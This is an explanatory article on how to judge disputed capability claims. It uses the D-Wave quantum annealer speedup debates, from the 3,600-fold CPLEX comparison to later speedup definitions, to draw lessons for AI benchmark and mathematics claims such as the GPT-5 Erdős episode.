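# Judging disputed capability claims by makers of quantum computers and AI models

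## Quantum annealers, AI models and disputes over what they can do

A capability claim is a statement that a system can do a task at a stated level, speed or cost. Makers of frontier computing systems make such claims whenever they launch a product, and customers, reporters and forecasters have to decide how much to believe. The vendors discussed here are D-Wave, a Canadian company that sells specialised quantum computers, and the developers of large AI models. In 2010 D-Wave announced that it had begun producing what it called the world's first commercial quantum computer, and in 2013 a consortium that included Google and NASA bought one, according to MIT News' *3Q*, an interview with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Physicists and computer scientists have argued ever since about whether these machines outperform ordinary computers. Because both sides published their numbers, the dispute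 is good practice for anyone who has to judge an AI developer's test results.

Even an honest vendor usually knows more than the people judging its claim. Its engineers chose the tests, saw which ones went badly, and know how many weeks they spent tuning each side of a comparison, while an outsider sees only a number and perhaps a chart. Shin, Smith and colleagues (2014) had to rely on data that another team had released when they questioned how an early D-Wave chip worked in *How "Quantum" is the D-Wave Machine?* An AI developer has an even larger advantage, because only the developer knows what text the model was trained on and how many versions it tried before the one it released.

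### The Ising problem

D-Wave's machines address one mathematical task, the Ising problem. It has a list of variables, s₁, s₂ and so on, each of which can be +1 or −1. Every variable carries a weight h of its own, and some pairs of variables share a weight J. The cost of a setting is

cost = Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

and the task is to find the setting with the lowest cost. Physicists call the cost "energy" and the best setting the "ground state", and an instance with conflicting random weights is a "spin glass". The formula follows Abel, Constantin and Nutricati (2026), in *Quantum Annealing*, a review of the field. Many of the D-Wave papers put minus signs before both sums, which reverses the meaning of a positive weight and changes nothing else.

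Take three variables, with h₁ = +1, the other two h's zero, and all three J's equal to −1. The pair weights then reward agreement, and h₁ pulls s₁ towards −1. Eight settings are possible:

| s₁ | s₂ | s₃ | Single-variable cost | Pair cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
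| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −4 |

The answer is the last row, with a cost of −4. Changing any single variable in the first row raises the cost from −2 to at least 0, so a method that changes one variable at a time and accepts only improvements would get stuck there.

Larger instances have many such traps, and each added variable doubles the number of rows, so a table for 108 variables would have about 3 × 10³² rows. Random weights also create conflicts. If J₂₃ were +1 instead of −1, no setting could satisfy all three pairs, because s₂ and s₃ cannot both agree with s₁ and still differ from each other. The problem is NP-hard, so in practice every known method slows down drastically on the worst instances as they grow. People outside physics care about the problem because they can rewrite many scheduling,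 routing and selection tasks in this form. Abel and colleagues give the example of choosing as many points in a network as possible with no two of them linked. Each chosen point earns a reward, and each linked pair of chosen points incurs a larger penalty.

### Three ways to anneal

Simulated annealing (SA) runs on an ordinary computer and is modeled on the slow cooling of metal. The program starts from a random setting, then repeatedly picks a variable and calculates how flipping it would change the cost. If the cost would fall, the program makes the flip. If the cost would rise by an amount ΔE, it makes the flip with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where T is a "temperature" that the program lowers as it runs, so that it becomes less likely to accept increases. Leaving the trap in the example requires accepting a rise of 2. The program accepts that flip 37% of the time at T = 2 and less than 2%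 of the time at T = 0.5.

Quantum annealing replaces the random flips with a physical process. Each variable becomes a qubit, a tiny superconducting circuit that can hold a combination, or superposition, of both values. A strong magnetic field first puts the whole chip into an equal superposition of every possible setting. The controls then weaken that field while turning up the weights h and J, and at the end the operator reads out an ordinary string of +1s and −1s. In theory, a perfectly isolated chip is guaranteed to reach the best answer if the change is slow enough, but the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Real chips are also noisy, so users run the same instance many times and keep the best result.

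The hope for an advantage rests on tunnelling, in which a quantum system passes through a barrier in the cost landscape instead of climbing over it. *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?* (2016), by Denchev, Boixo and colleagues at Google, gives a formula for how long each process takes. The time simulated annealing (SA) needs to climb a barrier of height ΔE grows as e^(ΔE/kT), where k converts the temperature T into energy. The time needed to tunnel through it grows as e^(αD), where D, the barrier's width, is the number of qubits that must flip together and α is a constant for a given barrier. Tunnelling should therefore be faster than SA where barriers are tall and thin.

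Quantum Monte Carlo (QMC) is, despite its name, another program for ordinary computers. It keeps many copies of the problem and adds a penalty whenever a variable differs from its counterpart in a neighbouring copy. It makes random changes much as SA does and gradually raises the penalty until the copies settle on a common answer. The spread across copies stands in for the superposition. Papers on D-Wave often call the annealing form of this method simulated quantum annealing.

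All three methods are heuristics, which look for good answers without proving that no better one exists. An exact solver supplies that proof, as the eight-row table does by listing every possibility. *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits* (Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues, 2013) reports that exact solvers took seconds on problems with 108 variables, but hours to days on those with 512 when they did not run out of memory. The annealing methods were faster by orders of magnitude, but the team still needed exact solvers to confirm when an annealer had found the best answer.

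### The wiring of the chip

A D-Wave chip cannot link every pair of qubits. The early machines used a layout called Chimera, a square grid of cells with eight qubits each. Within a cell, each of the four "left" qubits connects to all four "right" qubits, and no qubit connects to another on its own side. Left qubits also connect to their counterparts in the cells above and below, and right qubits to those in the cells on either side, so no qubit has more than six links. The D-Wave One had 16 cells and 128 qubits, 108 of them usable, and the D-Wave Two had 64 cells and 512 qubits.

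This network contains no triangles, so even the three-variable example above does not fit on it directly. To make it fit, one variable is given two qubits, one on each side of a cell, coupled so strongly that they agree. The three variables then use four qubits. When most pairs of variables in a problem interact, these chains of coupled qubits take up much of the chip. Abel and colleagues describe newer D-Wave layouts, Pegasus and Zephyr, that have more links and waste fewer qubits, but the mapping still adds some overhead.

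Most early tests avoided that overhead by using random instances drawn on the Chimera network itself, a choice Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues made deliberately. Such instances are sensible for studying the hardware, but they favor it in a performance rating because few customers have problems that match the chip's layout. Aaronson told MIT News that the loss in mapping a practical problem onto the chip might cancel a constant-factor lead. The layout also helps classical programs designed to exploit its cells, since they can treat eight tightly linked qubits as one large variable with 256 values. Shin and colleagues argued that the effective size of the 108-qubit instances was closer to 16.

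### Quantum, faster, useful

Much of the dispute mixed up three questions: whether the device uses quantum effects, whether it is faster than the alternatives, and whether anyone has a use for it. Answering yes to one does not settle the other two.

Earlier experiments had demonstrated tunnelling in D-Wave's type of circuit. In *Experimental signature of programmable quantum annealing*, Boixo, Albash and colleagues (2012) asked whether a whole annealing run was quantum too, or whether noise reduced it to the kind of thermal settling that SA imitates. At the University of Southern California (USC), they gave the D-Wave One an eight-variable problem with seventeen equally good answers. Sixteen form a cluster connected by flips of a single variable, and the seventeenth is at least four flips away from the cluster. Thermal settling should reach this lone answer at least as often as the average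 member of the cluster, while quantum annealing should reach it less often. In each of the thousands of arrangements the team tried, the lone answer turned up in at most about 3% of runs and the average cluster member in about 6%. The lone answer still turned up less often when the team reversed the signs of the problem, which they did in case a stray magnetic field was suppressing it.

The 108-qubit study of April 2013 tested whether this held at scale. The researchers ran 1,000 random instances 1,000 times each and recorded how often the device succeeded. Most instances were either very easy or very hard for it, giving a histogram with two humps. SA produced one hump, while QMC produced two, and the instances that were hard for QMC were largely the same ones that were hard for the device.

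Within weeks, *Classical signature of quantum annealing* (Smolin and Smith, 2013) presented a model without quantum mechanics that also gave two humps. *Comment on: "Classical signature of quantum annealing"* (Wang and colleagues, 2013) replied that the model failed to predict which instances were hard. Shin and colleagues then built a classical model that could. It treated each qubit as a small magnet that rotates under its neighbours' pull and receives random kicks, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the device's, slightly higher than QMC's. The 108-qubit success rates could therefore no longer distinguish a quantum machine from a classical one.

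Finer measurements could distinguish the D-Wave devices from QMC and the magnet model. *Reexamining classical and quantum models for the D-Wave One processor* (2014) examined the wrong answers the device gave as well as its success rates, and neither model fully matched those answers. In *Entanglement in a quantum annealing processor* (2014), Lanting, Przybysz and colleagues, most of them D-Wave employees, probed the energy levels of two- and eight-qubit groups and reported entanglement, a joint quantum state that no description of the separate qubits can capture. That result assumed a quantum model of the chip. Albash, Hen and Spedalieri tested the assumption in *Reexamination of the evidence for entanglement in a quantum annealer* (2015) and found that a fully quantum model reproduced the data, while the magnet model and QMC did not. By early 2016, Denchev and colleagues regarded the matter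 as settled. That seems right for groups of about eight qubits, but the evidence for the early chips as a whole was more indirect.

The resemblance to QMC supports the claim of quantum behaviour but weakens the claim of a speedup. In *D-Wave*, a blog post of May 2013, Aaronson accepted the evidence of quantum behaviour but denied that there was any speedup. He pointed out that QMC runs efficiently on ordinary computers. If the device does essentially what QMC does, it may be faster by some constant factor, but its lead should not keep widening as problems grow.

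Researchers define quantum speedup as the ratio of classical to quantum solution time as a function of problem size, and their results have varied with the problem instances they chose. Rønnow, Wang and colleagues used random instances in *Defining and detecting quantum speedup* (2014). Hen, Job and colleagues used instances with solutions known in advance in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015). D-Wave published its own study, *Quantum Annealing amid Local Ruggedness and Global Frustration* (2017). *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks* (2017) objected to the usual test problems, and *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) studied instances designed to reward tunnelling.

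Abel and colleagues see no evidence of a universal quantum advantage on real-world optimisation, though they note that annealers combined with classical software can be competitive on certain structured tasks. D-Wave's 2025 claim was instead about simulating magnetic materials. King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) had described the work in a preprint, *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, and D-Wave's press release, *Beyond Classical*, presented it as a "useful, real-world problem". Physics World's *D-Wave Systems claims quantum advantage but some physicists are not convinced* covers the first objections. The Simons Foundation's *Quantum Dynamics Breakthrough Overturns Claim of ‘Quantum Supremacy,’ Opens New Research Directions* (2026) describes work that renewed the challenge, and D-Wave (2026) replied within days. *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* (Hernández,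 2026) reports a further classical result.

| Date | Claim or challenge |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues report quantum annealing on 108 qubits |
| May 2013 | Catherine McGeoch and Cong Wang report a 3,600-fold lead over an exact solver; Aaronson disputes that it shows a speedup |
| May 2013 | Smolin and Smith offer a classical explanation of the two-humped histogram |
| January 2014 | Rønnow and colleagues find no evidence of speedup over a full set of random instances, up to 503 qubits |
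| January 2014 | Shin and colleagues match the 108-qubit data with classical magnets |
| February 2015 | Hen and colleagues find no evidence of speedup on their hardest instances |
| Late 2015 | Denchev and colleagues report a lead of about 10⁸ over SA on one processor core, on a crafted problem |
| January 2017 | *Quantum Annealing amid Local Ruggedness and Global Frustration* reports a lead of up to 2,600-fold over competing software |
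| March 2017 | *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks* challenges the test problems used for annealers |
| May 2017 | *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* reports better scaling than SA |
| March 2025 | King and colleagues publish in *Science* a simulation that they say classical computers cannot match |
| March 2025 | Groups at the Flatiron Institute and EPFL contest it with classical simulations, as Physics World reports |
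| 21 May 2026 | Flatiron and Boston University researchers publish a classical solution in *Science*, the Simons Foundation announces |
| 26 May 2026 | D-Wave responds that its result stands |
| August 2026 | Hernández reports classical computation more accurate than an annealer on some spin glasses |

### What an AI developer reports

An AI model has no native problem comparable to the Ising problem. Developers report its abilities through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A mathematics benchmark might consist of 500 questions with numerical answers, which a short program checks against a key. A coding benchmark might give the model a bug report and a codebase, then run tests to see whether the repair works. Essays and advice can't be checked this way, so people or another AI model must grade them.

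The score is usually a percentage with some sampling error, which launch announcements often leave out. If a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, its score is 80%, and the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), about 1.8 percentage points. On another 500 questions of the same kind, the model could easily score three points higher or lower.

A launch announcement for an AI model typically includes a table comparing its benchmark scores with those of its predecessor and a few rivals. The developer runs its own model inside a harness, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that surround the model during a test, and decides how long the model may reason and how many attempts it gets. For the rival models, the developer either runs the tests itself or copies the rivals' published scores, which may come from a different harness. It also decides which benchmarks to include. It discloses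 some of these choices in footnotes.

AI claims are in some ways harder to check than D-Wave's. Anyone can recompute the energy of an Ising setting by adding up its terms, and a random-number generator can quickly produce a thousand new instances. But good exam questions are slow and expensive to write, and once public they can end up in the next model's training data. The three questions from the D-Wave dispute still apply in altered form: whether a model works out its answers or recalls them, whether it beats the best alternative, and whether success on either count is worth much to the person paying for it.

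### The order of work

The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most work. Reading a paper to see what the vendor compared its system with takes an afternoon, while an independent rerun can take months. A weak comparison can make the rerun unnecessary.

1. State the claim. Write down the system, the task, the level of performance and the rival it is supposed to beat, in words that a test could prove wrong.
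2. Check the baseline, which is the rival method, model or group of people in the comparison. Find out whether a stronger one was available.
3. Check the test problems. Ask who chose them, and whether someone designed or selected them to suit the system.
4. Check the resources: computing time, hardware, money, number of attempts and human tuning on each side.
5. Seek replication by people independent of the vendor, who either rerun the test or match the result another way.
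6. Assign a probability to the claim as written in step 1.
7. Report the claim, the probability and the evidence that would change it.

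## Turning an announcement into a claim that can be tested

Nobody can test the sentence "the D-Wave Two is faster than an ordinary computer". One person might find a problem on which the machine wins, another a problem on which it loses, and both could say they had settled the matter. A testable version has six parts:

- the system and its version;
- the task, meaning what the system has to produce;
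- the baseline;
- the metric, such as seconds per solution or the percentage of questions answered correctly;
- the conditions: hardware, time limit, tools, number of attempts and any human help;
- the range of problems, meaning the set the test problems come from and how much of that set the claim covers.

For the D-Wave Two, the claim might read, "On random Ising problems drawn on the machine's own wiring, with up to 503 variables, the time the D-Wave Two needs to solve 99% of instances grows more slowly with problem size than the time simulated annealing (SA) needs on comparable hardware." A team with access to the machine and a good SA program could show this to be false, as Rønnow and colleagues roughly did in January 2014.

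### Five kinds of speedup

The baseline needs the most care, because "faster than a classical computer" can mean several things. Rønnow and colleagues start from a ratio,

S(N) = C(N) / Q(N)

where N is the size of the problem, Q(N) is the time the quantum device takes and C(N) is the time a classical computer takes. What matters most is whether S(N) keeps rising as N grows. Suppose both times grow as e^(c√N). If c is the same for both machines, S(N) stays flat, however large the device's lead. If c is 0.5 for the classical computer and 0.4 for the device, S(N) grows as e^(0.1√N), which multiplies any initial lead by 2.7 at 100 variables, 7.4 at 400 and about 22,000 at 10,000.

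C(N) depends on which classical algorithm the computer runs. The paper distinguishes five kinds of speedup by that choice, and each can be refuted in a different way.

| Kind of speedup | C(N) is the time taken by | What would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Provable | the best possible classical algorithm, with a proof that none can match the quantum one | an error in the proof, or an assumption that does not hold |
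| Strong | the best possible classical algorithm, whether or not anyone knows it | any classical algorithm that scales as well, even one found decades later |
| Unqualified ("quantum speedup") | the best classical algorithm available | an algorithm already available at the time that scales as well |
| Potential | one named classical algorithm, or a named set | a fair rerun against the same algorithms in which the lead stops growing |
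| Limited | classical algorithms that follow the same approach as the device | a classical version of that approach that scales as well |

Grover's quantum search algorithm provably finds an item in about the square root of the number of steps that any classical method needs, assuming that both can only query the list as a black box. Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring takes a time that grows polynomially with the number of digits, and every known classical method is much slower on large numbers. But nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, so a strong speedup for factoring may be real without anyone being able to confirm it.

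A vendor can claim a potential speedup simply by choosing a weak classical algorithm for comparison. Rønnow and colleagues accept this category only where researchers disagree about which algorithm is best, and they still expect a genuine attempt to find it. They introduced limited speedup for machines like D-Wave's, where it was unclear whether quantum effects helped at all. The natural comparisons for these machines are simulated annealing, quantum Monte Carlo (QMC) and classical models of rotating magnets. A machine could be faster than all three and still be slower than a classical program that works differently.

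Rønnow and colleagues point out that what counts as "best available" depends on a consensus that can change over time and differ between communities. A spin-glass physicist may choose annealing code tuned to the chip's layout, while a specialist in industrial scheduling may choose a general-purpose package, and each may think the choice obvious. Rønnow and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and an earlier comparison to this kind of difference. The earlier test ran generic optimisation software on one processor core, while theirs ran optimised code on a whole processor. A claim of unqualified speedup therefore needs a date and a named rival. A better algorithm published in June does not make a January claim wrong for its date, but repeating that claim in July would be a mistake.

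### The D-Wave Two on random problems

The 2014 test used the University of Southern California's D-Wave Two, which had 503 working qubits out of 512. The team set every single-variable weight to zero and gave each linked pair a random weight. The simplest set of instances used weights of +1 or −1. The finest used multiples of one seventh, which made the instances harder but more sensitive to errors in the chip's settings. An exact algorithm found the best answers. The team then ran each annealing method at least 1,000 times per instance and calculated how long each method would need to find the best answer with 99% probability.

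That time grew roughly as e^(c√N) on large problems for SA, QMC and the D-Wave Two. The team compared the device with SA after adjusting for the chip's working on all its qubits at once. In most cases, S(N) rose on small problems and then fell on larger ones. The data set as a whole showed no evidence of even a limited speedup. When programming and readout time were included, the device performed about as well as SA on a single processor, but only on large problems with the finer weights.

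Compared problem by problem at full size, the device was sometimes up to ten times faster than SA in pure annealing time, but in many cases it was at least 100 times slower. On the instances that suited the device best, S(N) kept rising when the weights were +1 and −1, but not when they were finer. The rise may have come from the chip's minimum run time, which was too long for small problems and so made its times seem to grow more slowly than they did. The paper called this part of the result inconclusive.

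It is easy to see how a machine can be much faster on some problems and no better overall. Take four made-up problems:

| Problem | Classical time | Device time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 s | 10 s |
| B | 10 s | 1 s |
| C | 100 s | 1,000 s |
| D | 1,000 s | 100 s |

The device is ten times faster on B and D. But each machine takes 1,111 seconds for the whole set, and a customer who can't tell beforehand which problem is which has to allow 1,000 seconds for each one on either machine. Rønnow and colleagues measure performance on nearly all problems with a "ratio of quantiles". They sort each machine's times separately and compare them at the same quantile, such as the time limit per problem that is long enough for 99% of the instances. In the example the two sorted lists are identical, so the ratio is always 1. To look for an advantage on some problems, they use "quantiles of the ratio". They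 divide one machine's time by the other's for each problem, then sort the results, which shows the tenfold speedups on B and D. They argue that the ratio of quantiles is the relevant measure for a device sold as a general optimiser.

A machine that is faster on only some problems can still be worth buying. In the example, a customer who ran both machines at once would never wait more than 100 seconds. But two classical heuristics would also complement each other in this way, so the pattern is weak evidence of a quantum effect. In *What happens when an unstoppable PR force hits an NP-hard problem?*, a blog post about the study, Aaronson read off one of its charts that the D-Wave Two did slightly better on about 10% of instances and SA did better on about 75%. He added that nobody knew how to identify the favourable 10% in advance. Daniel Lidar, one of the study's authors, then wrote to him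 that even this small lead disappears if one compares the device's best 10% with SA's best 10%.

The study left open whether the device might do better on other kinds of problem. Aaronson objected that no experiment could rule that out, since there is always another kind to try. He is right that the claim can't be refuted in that form, but it can be tested if the vendor has to name the kind of problem beforehand.

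### A ladder for AI claims

Nobody can prove that no person or rival model could match a given AI system, so AI has no counterpart to a provable speedup. AI claims do come in grades, though, according to how much they cover:

1. It solved one case.
2. It beats named models on one test.
3. It matches people under set conditions.
4. It works in ordinary use.

The weakest claim needs only one correct solution, and an error, an earlier solution or undisclosed human help would refute it. One solution doesn't show how often the system succeeds. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) discusses a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao that developers announce AI's mathematical successes but not its failures, and often omit the cost or the amount of human guidance.

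A benchmark from the research group Epoch AI shows what a well-specified claim on the second rung looks like. A model has to supply computer-checkable proofs for 68 hard problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) specifies one attempt per problem, with at most $300 and 72 hours for each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none, and neither did Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its successor, 5.1. The margin is thin, but luck is unlikely to explain Astra's two, because it solved one of them in all six attempts and the other in all four. Over all its attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra solved five problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI reported those extra results separately and left the score at 3%.

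Testing a claim that an AI model matches people requires comparing it with people. In the second round of First Proof, another project that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved in their own research but never published. Expert referees graded four AI systems' answers without knowing which system had written them, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. That result is impressive, but it combines the successes of all four systems, and the contributors had not worked under the same conditions as the AI systems. To claim that one model matches mathematicians, a developer would need that model's score and the scores of mathematicians given the same problems, time and reference material. The claim would fail if the mathematicians did clearly better.

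Claims about ordinary use need a different test, because customers write their own prompts and have to deal with the failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), most of the new AI results on Erdős problems before late May 2026 came from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models, which is good evidence that success did not depend on a laboratory's private tools. But The Decoder, an AI news site, reported early that year on a database of attempts in which only 1% to 2% had succeeded, mostly on easier problems. Liam Price, one of the most successful hobbyists, told Quanta Magazine that he lacked the mathematics to check the solutions himself. A claim about ordinary use has to account for the failures and the work of checking, so one brilliant solution or first place on a benchmark is not enough to support it.

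### GPT-5 and the "unsolved" Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems in his papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. On 12 October 2025 Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search" and had "solved" problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* (2025) reports two later posts. In the first, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote of ten problems "listed as open", and of partial progress on eleven more. In the second, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades.

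Bubeck's first post and the phrase "listed as open" were accurate, but "previously unsolved" was false. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that GPT-5 had found papers he did not know about. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes him as saying that "open" on his site means "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Like "best available", the word depends on whom one asks and when. Weil deleted the post. The Decoder also faulted Bubeck, who knew what the model had done but still used the phrase "found solutions", which can mean either solving the problems or finding published solutions.

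Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney later described the work in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They gave GPT-5 every problem marked open, as a link or a screenshot, and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the label. Their account supplies the parts that Weil's post lacked:

| Part | Weil's post | What Sawhney and Sellke describe |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with web search, run through ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and internal tools |
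| Task | "found solutions" | find a published solution, or failing that partial progress |
| Baseline | "previously unsolved" | at least one mathematician had searched for a solution and not found one |
| Metric | 10 problems, progress on 11 | 10 problems with a published solution, 10 with notable partial results |
| Conditions | none given | the same style of prompt for every problem, automated filtering, human checking of the papers |
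| Range | none given | every problem marked open, of which 685 remained at the end of October |

A sound headline would have been "GPT-5 with web search found published solutions to 10 of the roughly 700 Erdős problems that a leading website listed as open." Anyone could check that claim by reading the references for those 10 problems.

Some of the criticism, in turn, understated what the model had done. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them". The searches were harder than that suggests. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and proves a more general result in different vocabulary. The answer to problem 1043 was in a side comment between two theorems, with most of the proof in an earlier paper in German. On problem 848, GPT-5 contributed a new idea,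 which led to a solution when combined with suggestions from three people on Bloom's site.

A model can also reproduce a known proof without anyone noticing. In the same report, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had puzzled them for years. After several wrong attempts, it produced an elegant proof of half of the answer. They later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same proof almost three years earlier. In a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro found Alon's paper. Anyone announcing a new solution should at least run such a search first.

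On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate working with Price, announced that AI had solved problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. By 4 January 2026, the pair had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. Tao said AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously", after feedback on a first attempt and in the spirit of the question as the site's users had reconstructed it. He added that the result was new to the best of their knowledge, although similar results by similar methods existed.

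Weil's sentence was false in October, but less than three months later it had become true of a single problem. Much larger results followed. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous 1946 conjecture about points in the plane. Bloom, who had objected to the 2025 post and criticised the use of his list as a benchmark, considers this result and the AI solutions to problems 146 and 183 a watershed for AI in mathematical research.

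Even sound results need careful counting. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom found that the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements covered seven problems, and the agent had unambiguously resolved four of them. A fifth now counts as solved under one reading of the question, and two remain open.

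OpenAI's October 2026 release was far larger. The company disclosed that it had given its model about 4,000 problems from across mathematics, and it published results on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of those that were fully solved at 63%, or about 234 problems, which is 6% of the number attempted. The release included many of the 68 hard Erdős problems Bloom had picked out in August. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, including any solved by people working without AI.

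## Choosing what to compare against

In May 2013 BBC Radio reported that Google and NASA would share a machine said to be "up to 3,600 times faster than conventional computers". The editors of the Mathematical Optimization Society's *OPTIMA* (2015) later quoted the line with some irritation. The figure came from tests by Catherine McGeoch, a computer scientist at Amherst College, and Cong Wang, a graduate student at Simon Fraser University. They had timed a D-Wave Two with 439 working qubits against CPLEX, an optimisation package that IBM sells. The dispute was over their choice of CPLEX for the comparison and how they had set it up; nobody has shown that their timings were wrong.

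### Where the factor of 3,600 went

McGeoch and Wang generated 600 random Ising problems that matched the wiring of the D-Wave Two's chip, with between 32 and 439 variables. For each problem, the device spent 201 milliseconds on set-up and then ran 1,000 anneals of 0.29 milliseconds, or 0.491 seconds in all, and they kept the best of the 1,000 answers. CPLEX had up to 1,800 seconds on one processor core, about 3,670 times as long. No program found a better answer than the device on any of the 600 problems, and CPLEX proved 585 of the device's answers optimal.

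CPLEX is an exact solver that works by "branch and bound". It splits the possible settings into groups, calculates a lower limit on the cost within each group, and discards any group whose limit is no better than the best answer so far. If the limits are loose, it can discard very little. McGeoch and Wang used CPLEX's quadratic solver, for problems in which costs contain products xᵢxⱼ of variables that are 0 or 1. Sanjeeb Dash of IBM, in *A note on QUBO instances defined on Chimera graphs*, first posted in June 2013, replaced each product with a new variable z and four inequalities:

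z ≤ xᵢ, z ≤ xⱼ, z ≥ xᵢ + xⱼ − 1, z ≥ 0

The third inequality forces z to 1 if both x's are 1, and the others force it to 0 if either x is 0. So z always equals the product, but every expression is now linear, and CPLEX can calculate much tighter limits. With this standard trick, the same version of CPLEX solved the 439-variable problems in 25.6 seconds on average and 94 seconds at most, on one core of a laptop. Dash also changed some settings, without which the program took up to ten times as long, but McGeoch and Wang had run a pilot study to find good settings too.

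CPLEX spent most of the remaining time proving that its answer was the best. Even when Dash gave it the best answer at the start, it needed 22.8 seconds on average to confirm that nothing better existed. The D-Wave machine doesn't attempt this proof, so the natural comparison is with another heuristic. Dash wrote a very simple one that starts from a random setting and keeps flipping whichever variable improves the answer most. When no flip helps, it flips a random thirtieth of the variables and continues. In 0.25 seconds it almost always found the best answer to at least 99 of the 100 largest problems. Alex Selby's solver, written specifically for the chip's layout, needed about 0.01 seconds on similar problems.

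| Method | Proves its answer is best? | Time | Time divided by D-Wave's |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Wave Two | No | 0.491 s | 1 |
| CPLEX, quadratic form, one core | Yes | up to 1,800 s | up to 3,670 |
| CPLEX, linear form, one core, slowest problem | Yes | 94 s | 191 |
| CPLEX, linear form, one core, average | Yes | 25.6 s | 52 |
| Dash's local search, eight cores | No | 0.25 s | 0.51 |
| Simulated annealing (SA), eight cores, similar problems with 512 variables | No | about 0.02 s | 0.04 |
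| Selby's heuristic, one core, similar problems | No | about 0.01 s | 0.02 |

The top classical time is 180,000 times the bottom one. Reformulating the problem accounts for a factor of about 70, dropping the proof for about 100, and exploiting the chip's layout for the last 25. The device therefore went from 3,670 times faster than the classical method to about 50 times slower, though the device itself hadn't changed. These figures are rough because the processors differed and Selby's problems were similar but not identical. Dash's note gives eight cores for the local search, while his later article with Jean-François Puget in *OPTIMA* gives four. The device also tended to find its best answer after about a quarter of a second, so the local search is better described as tying with the device than beating it.

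The original ratio mostly reflected how hard it is to prove an answer optimal. Dash deleted the single-variable weights from the same problems, and CPLEX then ran for more than 20,000 seconds on some of them. Simulated annealing takes about 0.12 seconds on problems of that kind. If the device still took half a second, a vendor who chose those problems for the launch could have advertised a speedup of more than 40,000 times.

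McGeoch and Wang had a defensible result. On random problems that matched the D-Wave Two's own wiring, the machine returned answers in half a second. CPLEX's quadratic solver took up to half an hour to find equally good answers and prove them optimal.

### Whether tuning the rival is fair

Aaronson called the CPLEX comparison "rigged". He pointed out that before it reached the press, the physicist Matthias Troyer's group had already spent a few months writing simulated annealing code that beat the earlier D-Wave One by a factor of about 15 on the machine's native problems. He rejected the objection that this was unfair to the device. D-Wave had spent roughly $100 million and hundreds of person-years on hardware for a single problem that the company itself had defined, he argued, so it was reasonable to give one professor and a few postdocs a few months to write competing code.

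McGeoch's own statements were more careful than the headlines. In Amherst College's press release, Rooney (2013), *In first head-to-head speed test with conventional computing, quantum computer wins*, she said the machine was "thousands of times faster than anything I'm aware of" on the exact problem it was built for, but that on more general problems "it competes". She called the study "a first word". She and Wang had also tested two other programs, which McGeoch described in a talk abstract as an open-source version of the tabu search heuristic and a branch-and-bound solver that had done well in a competition. According to Aaronson, the device's lead over tabu search was much smaller, and the paper suggested trying highly tuned heuristics next.

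The best defence of using CPLEX came from Troyer, whose group had written the faster code. In *OPTIMA* he wrote that a scientist should compare a special-purpose device with special-purpose software, but that for a practitioner it may make sense to compare a commercial device with the best general-purpose commercial package. A logistics firm does not employ spin-glass physicists who could write special-purpose software. If it would otherwise buy CPLEX and use it untuned, the new machine has to beat untuned CPLEX.

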